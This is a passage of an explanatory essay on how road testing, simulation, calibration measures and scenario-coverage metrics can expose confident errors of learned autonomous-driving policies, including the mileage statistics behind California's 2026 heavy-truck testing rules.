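# Detecting confident errors of learned driving policies through road testing

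## What a confident error of a driving policy is

A learned driving policy is a model, trained on data, that turns what a vehicle observes into a planned path or a control command. Developers now run such policies on public roads in robotaxis, freight trucks and private cars. These policies make mistakes, and many mistakes come with some warning, such as the vehicle slowing, stopping or calling a person for help. A confident error is a wrong driving decision made without warning. An error counts as confident if the system's recorded uncertainty is low at the time or, when the system records none, if the vehicle carries on without slowing, stopping or asking for help.

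When a vehicle moves smoothly into a dangerous manoeuvre, it shows none of the hesitation that would give the safety driver time to take over and would appear in the log. Until something goes wrong, the recording looks like ordinary good driving. Whether road testing and simulation catch such errors before they hurt somebody depends partly on where in the driving system the mistake arises.

### From sensors to motion

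In a modular design, separate pieces of software run in sequence. Perception detects and tracks road users, obstacles, signs and free space from sensor data. Prediction estimates where the other road users will go over the next few seconds. The planner sets the path and speed, and the controller turns them into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* describes a self-driving truck with a broadly similar design. Its cameras detect the colour of traffic lights, its radar works in rain and fog, and its long-range lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects objects more than 450 metres away.

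An end-to-end design replaces this chain with one network, or several trained together, that turns sensor input into a planned path. *CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for this design. In a modular system, an engineer decides what perception passes to the planner, and the planner never receives the rest. A jointly trained network can learn what to pass on, including small cues to what another road user intends. *CATPlan* also concedes that nobody yet knows how to guarantee the safety of such a system.

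The design also affects what engineers can find out after a mistake. If a truck mishandles a traffic light, Aurora wants its engineers to be able to ask whether the system failed to detect the signal, misread its state, mispredicted what another driver would do, or decided wrongly. Missing or misreading the signal is an error of sensing, while driving through a light that the system had correctly recorded as red is an error of deciding. A misprediction is harder to classify, but it is closer to an error of deciding, since the sensors may have reported everything that was there. Engineers can answer these questions only if the system keeps intermediate results, such as a recorded state for the light, and a pure end-to-end network need not produce any.

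A driving policy can make a wrong decision even when it senses the scene perfectly. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead. The sensible choice may be to take another route or turn around, even if the lanes are physically clear. A planner that considers only free space would drive past, and better lidar would not correct that error.

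### How a policy learns to drive

Most learned planners start by imitating human drivers. Engineers record human driving, have the network plan a path for each recorded moment, and adjust the network to shrink the distance between its path and the one the human took. Xiong and colleagues call this distance the imitation loss, and note that developers often add a collision loss, which penalises plans that pass too close to the recorded paths of other objects. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues trained a small planner of this kind on about 177,000 examples for *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). It takes the centreline of the lane and two seconds of the vehicle's own motion as input, and plans the next eight seconds as points half a second apart.

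The training target is an average over all those examples, so a situation that appears in only a few of them has little effect on it. Bagnell (2024) says in *AI Alignment*, a post for Aurora, that data-driven methods are weakest in very rare scenarios, such as wrong-way traffic on an interstate. Experts may never have demonstrated these scenarios, or may have driven badly because the scenarios were new to them too. A planner trained by imitation can also rely on the wrong cue, or drift as small deviations accumulate.

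Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, a scoring function assigns a reward or penalty, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Waymo trains its driver partly in this way. The British company Wayve used the method in a real car in an early demonstration. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, the car learned to drive in a day from camera footage and occasional corrections by a safety driver. Reinforcement learning can produce manoeuvres that appear in no recording of human driving. But the policy is trained only on situations that occur in the simulator or on the road, and it improves only by the measure its designers chose.

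Aurora combines ideas from both. Its system proposes many possible paths, ranks them, and follows the best. It ranks them with a reward function, which engineers fit by inverse reinforcement learning so that the driving of human experts is the most probable choice.

### How much of the planner developers say is learned

In their own accounts from 2025 and 2026, the companies all put learning at the centre of planning and differ mainly in what they add to it. Aurora's system drives as it learned to from experts, within limits set by hand-written rules that Aurora calls invariants, such as stopping at red lights. NVIDIA sells an end-to-end network for the core driving task, with a "classical" safety system running in parallel. Motional, a robotaxi developer, is moving from rule-based planning to a learned planner as a step towards a fully end-to-end vehicle. Wayve trains a single model for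 the entire task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Tesla's approach is similar to Wayve's. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators about its driver-assistance product FSD (Supervised), describes a system built around a neural network that imitates good human driving. Tesla argues that the system's path comes from a continuous probabilistic optimisation and so does not fit regulations written for deterministic, rule-based systems. It also stresses that a human driver must supervise at all times.

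Waymo has been the most critical of relying entirely on a learned system. Its path planning is learned too, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, has no refresh button.

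A second layer is worth having, but how much it helps against confident errors depends on whether it fails on different occasions from the planner. Waymo's validation layer is AI-based, and the company's 2025 post says that its driver, its simulator and the automated "Critic" that grades the driving all derive from one foundation model. That model also generates signals for validating paths. If the foundation model never learned something about burning vehicles, for example, the models that drive, simulate and grade might all share the gap. Waymo may well have guarded against this, but neither post gives the evidence needed to tell, such as how often the layer overrules the planner and how often it fails to when it should.

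### Two senses of confidence

Confidence can be a number, such as the probability that the ranking in a system like Aurora's assigns to the chosen path. It can also come from an ensemble of models trained separately on the same task. Engineers treat confidence as high when the models' planned paths lie close together and low when the paths spread out.

Many planners give no such number. Xiong and colleagues point out that typical end-to-end systems forecast several possible paths for every other road user, with a probability for each, but produce only one path for their own vehicle. Their add-on estimates the missing collision risk.

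The confidence of these systems can only be judged from their behaviour. Aurora's truck, for example, responds to trouble by cleaning a dirty sensor, slowing down when conditions get worse, or, in severe cases, finding a safe place to pull over. It may also bring in a remote specialist. A vehicle is confident in the behavioural sense when it proceeds without any of these responses.

However, a car's behaviour is a poor guide to what its planner is doing. Motional tested an experimental learned planner together with CW-Net, a tool that displays which concepts the planner's decisions are based on. In one test, the car detected a cyclist and stopped, as it should. But the display indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account, and later analysis confirmed that a safety backup had stopped the car. Without the display, the safety driver would have had little reason to suspect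 the planner's error.

The numbers have a weakness of their own, which shows up in the arithmetic. Bagnell uses the maximum-entropy model of decision making, in which the probability of a path is the exponential of its reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the proposed paths:

P(path i) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

With two proposals, a reward advantage of 4.6 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 99%. Subtracting 100 from both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, because it depends only on their difference. A high probability therefore means that one proposal scored much higher than the others on the learned scale, even if it is a bad proposal or the training data contained nothing like the scene.

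Researchers therefore distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible. For example, an oncoming driver may or may not give way, and even a model that has seen a million such encounters can only assign probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data of the right kind would reduce it. Xiong and colleagues note that perception systems often model aleatoric uncertainty to some extent, as when a detector attaches a probability to each object, but only some work estimates epistemic uncertainty, with ensembles or related methods. This gap makes confident errors harder to detect, because a policy can estimate sensibly whether the oncoming driver will give way and still have no measure of how unfamiliar the junction is.

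"Confidence" also has a statistical meaning, unrelated to the policy's state. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains the classical version. When a tester claims 95% confidence that a failure rate is below some bound after a test without failures, it means that a rate above the bound would have produced a failure-free test at most 5% of the time. The tester's confidence is in a claim about the whole vehicle, and the tester can have it even if the policy is confidently wrong about one type of junction.

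### Calibration, and why an average can mislead

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a calibrated policy makes 1,000 decisions at 80% confidence, about 800 of them are right. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the decisions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of decisions:

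ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in bin b and N the total. A score of zero means that confidence and accuracy agree in every bin. (For driving, somebody must first settle what counts as right, which is harder than for labelling pictures since several paths are often acceptable.)

Suppose a policy makes 10,000 decisions, all at 99% confidence, and 100 of them are wrong. All the decisions fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 99%, so the expected calibration error is zero, the best possible score.

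But suppose the policy encounters one kind of situation only 100 times, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and makes all 100 of its mistakes there. It is then 99% confident and always wrong in that situation, and slightly underconfident everywhere else, where it is always right. The calibration score is still zero because the formula doesn't take the situation into account.

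Sorting the decisions by situation as well as by confidence helps only a little. The gap for the police officer encounters is 99 percentage points, but they make up only 1% of the total, so they add 0.99 points to the weighted average. The other 9,900 decisions have a gap of one point and add another 0.99. The new score is just under 2%, which few people would find alarming. To see the problem, one has to look at the police officer encounters separately, which requires having thought to group them.

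The problem is worse when the situation is rare. If only one of the 10,000 decisions involves the officer, and the policy gets only that one wrong, it is right 99.99% of the time with 99% confidence. It then looks underconfident overall, and an engineer might reasonably raise its confidence.

### Where developers look for errors

Developers first define the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Aurora's 2025 ODD included public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 miles per hour, by day and night. Its software bars autonomous driving outside the ODD and uses various triggers to detect conditions that the restrictions missed. These precautions help with fog or an unsuitable road, but much less with a strange event on a suitable road, such as a vehicle burning on a dry Texas highway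 at noon.

Within the domain, developers use several kinds of test.

- **Road testing with a safety driver.** The system drives in real traffic while a trained person watches and takes over if necessary. Any switch from automated to human control, whether the driver or the system makes it, is a disengagement.
- **Driverless testing.** Nobody on board can take over. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists robotaxis with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area and unsupervised ones in six cities in Texas and Florida. Waymo argues that driving alone reveals novel situations which human supervisors might unconsciously smooth over, although by then there is also no supervisor to prevent the crash.
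- **Track tests.** Staff stage chosen events, such as an emergency stop, on private ground. They can repeat a dangerous event safely, but only one that somebody thought to stage.
- **Open-loop simulation.** The computer replays recorded driving and compares the policy's planned path with what the human driver did. The plan changes nothing in the replay, so a policy never has to live with the results of its own mistakes.
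- **Closed-loop simulation.** The policy's actions move the simulated vehicle, and it must deal with whatever follows. In some versions the other traffic also reacts, while in others it repeats its recorded movements regardless.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same planners in opposite order. Dauner and colleagues ran planners through 15-second scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Their small imitation planner scored 86 out of 100 in open loop but at most 54 in closed loop. A simple rule-based planner more than twenty years old scored 38 in open loop and at least 76 in closed loop. The simulator gave every planner perfect information about its surroundings, so the experiment could reveal only errors in decisions, not in sensing.

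Any of these tests might include the situation that a policy gets wrong. Encountering that situation would not be enough to expose the error, since Motional's car encountered the cyclist and stopped. Which of these tests would expose a confident error, and how would anyone notice it?

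## How many miles it takes to meet a rare error

The most direct way to expose an error is to drive until it happens. When the error is rare, this can take an enormous number of miles, and we can estimate how many without knowing how the policy works.

### Where 275 million miles comes from

Suppose a vehicle fails at an average rate of λ failures per mile. "Failure" can mean whatever the tester wants to count, such as deaths, crashes or turns into oncoming traffic. If the rate is constant and the failures are independent of each other, the number of failures in M miles follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, use it for hazardous events in general:

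P(k failures) = (λM)ᵏ × exp(−λM) / k!

For k = 0, this reduces to:

P(no failures) = exp(−λM)

For 95% confidence, the tester sets the probability of a clean test, e^(−λM), equal to 0.05, which gives λM = ln 20, or about 3. A clean test of M miles therefore rules out failure rates above about 3/M per mile, and ruling out rates above λ takes about 3/λ clean miles.

The best-known application is a study by the research organisation RAND, which Zhao and colleagues use for comparison. The study used the American traffic death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 (a more exact value of ln 20) by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

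This assumes that nobody dies. If one person does, the same method requires about 435 million miles. RAND's figure for a vehicle 20% better than human drivers was almost 5 billion miles, a distance over which Zhao and colleagues would expect about 43 deaths.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) compares the 275 million miles with the 20 million that Waymo had driven at the time. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles, although no single version of its software drove them all. Less serious events require fewer test miles. Morton and colleagues cite an estimate of 530,000 miles between police-reported crashes in the United States, so a system would need to drive about 1.6 million miles without one to match the human rate.

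### A flawed vehicle and a perfect one

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the same difficulty in another way. They work for Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance systems. Suppose a vehicle has an accident with probability p in each hour of driving, and the tester drives for 1/p hours, long enough to expect one accident. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1/p times. They prove that this is at least e⁻², or 13.5%, whenever p is below 0.1. (For very small p it is closer to e⁻¹, or 37%.)

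A test of about 1/p samples cannot reliably distinguish a vehicle with a small probability p of an accident per sample from one that never has accidents. In more than a third of such tests, the flawed vehicle will also have no accidents, so no analysis of accident counts can tell the two apart.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the human rate of fatal accidents to be one in a million hours. At 30 miles per hour, they need 30 million miles of testing to show that a vehicle matches that rate, and 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer. The first figure is much lower than RAND's because they assume a death rate per mile about three times as high and count 1/p miles rather than 3/p. By their own lemma, 30 million miles without a fatal accident would be weak evidence, since a vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 37% chance of achieving that.

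All these calculations also assume that the test miles resemble the miles the vehicle will drive later. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a developer could accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads, where no other road user challenges the policy. These miles count fully towards M, but they only bound the failure rate on empty roads.

### What prior evidence buys

Testers usually know something about a vehicle before it goes on the road, for example from simulation or from checking parts of the design. With Bayesian statistics, they can express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a prior in full detail.

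Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the tester for much less. In their conservative Bayesian inference, the tester states an engineering goal ε for the failure rate and a probability θ that the vehicle already meets it. The tester also sets a lower limit on the failure rate, since a tyre can fail even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim the tester wants to make.

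For a test without failures, this worst prior has only two points. It places the probability θ exactly at the goal, the worst rate that still meets it. It places the rest just above p, the rate that the tester wants to rule out, where a dangerous vehicle is most likely to get through the test unnoticed. Bayes' theorem then gives:

odds that the rate is below p = θ/(1 − θ) × exp((p − ε) × M)

Suppose the goal is a vehicle a hundred times safer than human drivers, but the claim is only that it is as safe as they are. A tester who is 90% sure beforehand that the vehicle meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the tester has to multiply those odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. A tester who starts at 10% has to multiply odds of 1 to 9 by 171, which takes 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

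So the saving is real, but in the 69-million-mile case most of the confidence was there before the test began. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this prior confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that in the standard designs the backup controller uses the same perception software as the main one, so verifying the controller leaves out the part most likely to be wrong. I expect such a backup to help more with errors of deciding than with errors of perception, provided that it recognises the manoeuvre as dangerous. Zhao and colleagues consider how to justify prior beliefs as strong as driving requires to be an unsolved problem.

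However many clean miles the vehicle drives, the method never supports a claim better than the goal ε, because the tester gave no reason to believe in anything better. A single death also raises the miles needed from 69 million to about 1.6 billion, by my calculation from the paper's formula. Under the worst prior for this case, a vehicle that meets the goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the vehicle hasn't met it.

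Morton and colleagues use a different prior, a Gamma distribution, whose two parameters work like a count of failures and a count of test distances. Real test results add to these counts, so prior evidence can be treated as extra test miles. For example, a belief with a mean of 0.5 failures per test distance and a variance of 0.1 is equivalent to 2.5 failures in five test distances, although nobody has driven them.

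Prior evidence, such as simulation results, can also increase the amount of road testing required. Morton and colleagues set the acceptable rate at one failure per test distance and required 95% credibility that a vehicle met it. Precise prior evidence pointing to a rate of 0.5 reduced the testing needed. Evidence pointing to 0.9 reduced it only when very precise, and made the requirement stricter when moderately precise. Evidence pointing to a rate of 1 always made the requirement stricter. Simulation results showing that a vehicle is barely safe enough may therefore be a reason to do more road testing.

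### What a software update does to earlier miles

The arithmetic so far holds only if the vehicle stays the same throughout the test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning code restarts the count, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a failure that was absent from the first 30 billion miles. Jackson and colleagues also argue that code changes invalidate the earlier statistics.

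Taken literally, this is too strict. A change to how a car parks gives us little reason to discount its record on motorways, and with hand-written software engineers can sometimes show which behaviours a change affects. This is much harder for a learned policy, because retraining adjusts weights that the network uses in many situations. A fix for roadworks might alter what the car does at a level crossing. Engineers would probably notice if the car began to drive badly on ordinary roads, but they are less likely to notice a new error in a situation that arises once in a million miles, so the strict view is close to right for rare confident errors.

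Miles driven before a learned policy changed may still be partly useful for estimating the overall failure rate, because a simple safety subsystem may largely determine that rate. If the subsystem stays the same, the rate might stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. Zhao and colleagues consider this argument but call it a first approximation, because a changed policy leads to different dangerous situations, which the subsystem may handle less well.

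Testers can also extrapolate the trend. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models, which forecast failures in software that engineers keep repairing, to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's testing. After they corrected the models for bias in their past forecasts, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. This is useful for planning tests, but they warn that good past forecasts cannot give high confidence in the forecast after the latest change, which is the one that matters for safety. An update could greatly increase the failure rate, and the forecast would not change until the next failure.

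If a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and receives new software every month, each version drives about 8.3 million miles. Without data from earlier versions, a failure-free month rules out only failure rates above one per 2.8 million miles.

### From estimating a rate to finding an error

An engineer who wants to find and fix an error does not need to establish the death rate of the whole vehicle. One clear sighting may be enough. The relevant number is then the chance that the test produces at least one sighting, which depends on three things besides the distance M:

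- e, the number of encounters per mile, where an encounter is one occasion on which the vehicle meets a given kind of scenario, such as a cyclist coming out from behind a parked van
- q, the chance that the policy makes the error in an encounter
- r, the chance that somebody recognises the error when it happens.

On average the vehicle has M·e encounters, makes M·e·q errors, and somebody recognises M·e·q·r of them. If the encounters are independent, the number of recognised errors is again approximately Poisson, and the chance that it is zero is exp(−M·e·q·r). So:

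P(at least one finding) = 1 − exp(−M·e·q·r)

If an error happens once in 500,000 miles on average, a 500,000-mile test has a 63% chance (1 − exp(−1)) of finding it, provided somebody recognises every occurrence. If they recognise only one in five (r = 0.2), the chance falls to 18%. A 95% chance at that recognition rate takes about 7.5 million miles, because M·e·q·r must be about 3.

A low r has the same effect as a short test. Halving r doubles the miles needed, just as it would if the error were half as common. Developers routinely report miles, but mileage totals don't include r.

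### Why confidence makes errors harder to recognise

If an error causes a crash, r is close to one. But most wrong decisions probably cause no harm at the time. For example, a car can drive through a red light at an empty junction without hitting anything. The safety driver may miss the error while looking elsewhere, or a backup may hide it, as happened when Motional's car stopped for the cyclist.

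Engineers can look for such errors in the recordings afterwards, but a large fleet records far more driving than people can watch. They can limit their review to moments when the policy reported high uncertainty, or when the vehicle braked hard or requested assistance. This works well for errors made with high uncertainty, but it tends to miss confident errors because they rarely trigger any of these signals.

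Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the errors in flagged recordings, and people notice 5% of the unflagged errors in other ways. If the system flags 80% of hesitant errors, r is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%. If it flags only 2% of confident errors, r is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05, or just under 7%. For an error that happens once in 500,000 miles, testers would need to drive about 2 million miles in the first case and 22 million in the second to have a 95% chance of finding it.

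There is a further effect if engineers use the flagged recordings as new training data. The policy should get better at the situations it was unsure about, and the errors that remain will increasingly be confident ones. The number of flagged errors per mile would then fall faster than the number of errors. (A random sample of unflagged recordings would help to correct for this, though for a rare error the sample would have to be very large.)

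Similar choices affect what a regulator sees. California used to require companies testing autonomous vehicles to report every disengagement, including precautionary ones. Under new rules, a company must report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules, the California Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

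There is a good case for this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a company can avoid disengagements by testing on easy roads, and that near-accidents may be a poor guide to accidents in rare, difficult cases. Zhao and colleagues add that using the disengagement rate as a safety measure gives companies a reason to lower the rate without making the vehicle safer. But a precautionary takeover is sometimes the only evidence of a confident error, because the driver disliked what the car was about to do and took over first. It is also debatable whether a planner that works as trained but selects a bad action has malfunctioned. Applicants for driverless permits must also report braking events, but those reports miss cases where the policy fails to brake.

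### Two errors with the same rate

The formula depends only on the product of e and q, so two errors can be equally hard to find on the road but need completely different tests. For example, two errors could each happen once in a million miles, one because its trigger is rare but always causes it, and the other because it occurs in a common scenario that the policy almost always handles well. The table assumes that somebody recognises every error.

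| | Rare trigger | Common scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per mile (e) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of erring per encounter (q) | 100% | 1% |
| Expected encounters in 500,000 miles | 0.5 | 50 |
| Chance of a finding in 500,000 road miles | 39% | 39% |
| Chance of a finding in ten repeats of the scenario | 100% | about 10% |
| Repeats needed for a 95% chance | 1 | 299 |

The first error is trivial to expose once somebody thinks of the scenario, because a test track or simulator needs to present it only one time. But the scenario is hard to think of, because in 61% of tests of this length the vehicle never meets the trigger, and the recordings contain nothing to suggest it.

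The second error occurs in a scenario that engineers know well. After 500,000 miles they have about 50 recordings of it, and there is a 61% chance that the vehicle drove correctly in all of them. By the same rule of 3, fifty successes are still consistent with an error rate as high as about 6% per encounter. If the engineers then stage the scenario ten more times, they will probably see ten more successes and stop testing it. They need hundreds of repeats, or a method such as importance sampling, which makes failures more frequent in simulation and then corrects the estimate for the increase.

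The repeats also have to differ from each other, because the values of e and q depend on how one describes the scenario. A 1% error rate at left turns may really be a 100% error rate at left turns with a low sun and a white van in the oncoming lane. With the finer description, the second error becomes the first, and repeating the left turn at noon, even a thousand times, would then never expose it. The 299 in the table therefore applies only if the conditions for each repeat are sampled independently from all those in which the left turn occurs, as they are in road encounters.

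### California's 500,000 miles

Most of these considerations apply to California's new rules for autonomous trucks. The state finalised the rules on April 28, 2026, and had previously excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires a manufacturer of heavy vehicles to test for 500,000 autonomous miles with a driver before testing without one. Of these, 100,000 must be in California, within the intended ODD, and the rest may come from other states. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires another 500,000 miles without a driver before the manufacturer can deploy the vehicles commercially. The requirement for ordinary light vehicles is 50,000 miles at each of these two steps.

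The rules do not require these miles to be free of failures. If they were, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence would be 3 divided by 500,000, or six per million miles, whatever the tester counts as a failure. That bound is about 550 times RAND's human rate for deaths and about three times the human rate for police-reported crashes that Morton and colleagues cite, although that crash rate covers all vehicles and the rate for trucks may differ.

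If both steps are completed without an error, the upper bound over the full million miles is three errors per million miles. For the 100,000 miles in California alone, the bound is 30 per million, which matters for any error that depends on something specific to Californian roads. For light vehicles, the bound after one error-free step of 50,000 miles is 60 per million.

The requirement works better as a search for errors. Half a million miles will very probably expose an error that happens every 50,000 miles, even if people recognise only one in three. An error that happens once in a million miles has a 39% chance of being recognised in the first step if people recognise it every time it happens, and about a 10% chance if they recognise it one time in five (r = 0.2). In the driverless step, r may rise because no safety driver prevents the consequences of errors, or fall because nobody on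 board notices errors that have no consequences.

Besides the mileage threshold, California's rules require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, and the department can refuse a permit if it finds the risk unreasonable. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, most of the prior confidence has to come from the safety case, because the miles can add so little. Half a million clean miles would multiply the odds that a truck's death rate is below the human rate by about 1.005.

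The mileage rules also do not require the miles to be driven with one version of the software. After deployment, a manufacturer must apply for an amended permit for changes such as using new types of road, entering new areas, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, and heavy vehicles then need a further 250,000 test miles. The California DMV's list of such changes does not include software updates, so a retrained planner could enter service without having driven any of the million miles, although the manufacturer must certify that it will make updates when safety requires them, and the department can ask for more information.

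## How coverage of test scenarios is measured

Testers can measure scenario coverage by listing the situations that matter and reporting what share of them their tests included. A mileage total does not record which situations the vehicle met. For rare errors, scenario coverage has an advantage over mileage because a simulator can present a listed situation on demand and repeat it after every software update.

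High coverage would be good evidence against confident errors if the list of test scenarios left out nothing important and the policy behaved the same way in all the situations each scenario covers.

### From a sentence to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel and colleagues, 2018) proposed the three levels of detail that testers usually use to describe scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words that experts can discuss. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario fixes a value for each parameter so that a simulator can run it. *SceML* (2021), which presents a graphical language for writing scenarios, takes one example through all three levels.

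| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | The vehicle turns right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses the street |
| Logical | Lane 2.5 to 3.5 m wide, vehicle at 1.0 to 2.0 m/s, bicycle at 0.8 to 1.2 m/s |
| Concrete | Lane 3.0 m wide, vehicle at 1.3 m/s, bicycle at 1.0 m/s |

The number of concrete scenarios depends on how finely the tester divides the ranges. This example has 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 scenarios with steps of 0.1 and 3,969 with steps of 0.05. The same 300 tests would cover half of the coarser grid and less than 8% of the finer one.

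Even a concrete scenario may leave much unspecified. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix every participant's trajectory from those that fix only attributes such as a speed. In the second kind, a bicycle can be in quite different places in two runs of the same scenario.

### Shares of a list

The simplest measure is the share of ODD conditions, such as road types, weather and light, that the tests have included. Testers first have to divide continuous conditions into bands. Dusk, for example, could count as day, night or a band of its own. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 require a well-defined coverage of the operational domain but leave the boundaries of the bands to other standards or to expert judgement.

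The same calculation works for scenario categories or ranges of a parameter. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) also lists requirements coverage and situation coverage, which includes the vehicle's internal situation as well as its surroundings.

A useful measure of coverage should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) takes this requirement from earlier work on robot testing. The requirement rules out miles driven, which have no upper limit, and the number of failures found, because nobody knows the total.

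Most of these measures count only exposure to scenarios, so a vehicle could drive badly in every scenario on the list and still achieve full coverage. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter ratio that divides the number of different tests with a verified safe result by the minimum number of tests that the ODD requires. This is better, but it depends on recognising unsafe driving. If the test checks only for collisions, running a red light at an empty junction would count as a safe result.

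### What 100% meant on German motorways

De Gelder and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO ask whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD and whether they describe everything in the recordings they came from. These questions need different metrics because scenarios can describe a recording fully even when the recording contains only part of the ODD.

They tried their metrics on HighD, a dataset of cars and trucks filmed by drones at six locations on German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the test vehicle and used software to extract over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, such as a vehicle cutting in ahead. They also described the surrounding traffic with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left".

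**Tag-based coverage** addresses the ODD. Let N(L, C) be the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L, and let n be the number the tester wants for each pairing of tag and category. Each pairing earns credit up to n, and the metric averages the credit:

Coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The sum runs over all 180 pairings. With n = 10, coverage was 100%, because even the pairing with the fewest scenarios had 12. In those scenarios, the test vehicle changed lane with a vehicle behind it while another vehicle moved to the right. With n = 100, the overall score calculated from the published counts is 96.6%, although that pairing has only 12% of the scenarios it needs. As with calibration error, the average can be good even when there is a large gap in a rare situation.

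**Time-based coverage** with n = 1 is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. With a higher n, scenarios that happen in parallel also raise the score. About 75% of moments belonged to a scenario. In the rest, the surrounding traffic fitted none of the 10 categories or there was no other vehicle nearby. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would raise the score to 100%. Replacing all the categories with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also raise it to 100%, but the tester would learn almost nothing from the result.

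**Actor-based coverage** is the share of relevant road users who are main actors in at least one scenario. The tester decides who is relevant, here everyone who enters an imaginary box around the test vehicle. Coverage reached 100% only for vehicles ahead in the same lane and within 10 metres. Extending the box to 15 metres brought in vehicles that no scenario treated as main actors, because they were in front of the vehicle that the test vehicle was following.

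Vehicles that aren't counted as main actors can matter a great deal. If the leading vehicle swerves around a stopped car, the policy suddenly has the stopped car in front of it, but De Gelder and colleagues' "cut-out" category counts only the swerving vehicle as a main actor.

**Actor-over-time-based coverage** measures the share of each road user's time in the box during which at least one scenario includes them, then averages these shares. The results were similar to those of the actor-based metric but generally a bit lower.

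This list describes cars and trucks on motorways, so a vehicle could have 100% tag-based coverage on it without having met a pedestrian or a traffic light. De Gelder and colleagues also warn that software can inflate the metrics by detecting scenarios that did not happen, and that the metrics do not fall when road users are missing from the recordings. Adding categories to account for more of the recordings creates rare pairings, which makes full tag-based coverage harder to reach. De Gelder and colleagues leave open how much coverage is enough.

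### Sorting recordings automatically

On motorways filmed from above, simple rules can sort scenarios by lane changes and speeds. City driving is harder to sort, and having people label it is expensive. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University and the autonomous vehicle developer Nuro trained a small neural network to label it instead.

Their list comes from a large American study of human driving and contains 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across the test vehicle's path. The method has two stages:

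1. They took 10,000 scenes from a fleet's recordings, each 5 to 15 seconds long, and used 8,000 of them to fine-tune a large vision-language model to answer yes or no for each type of conflict. The model then labelled another 80,000 scenes.
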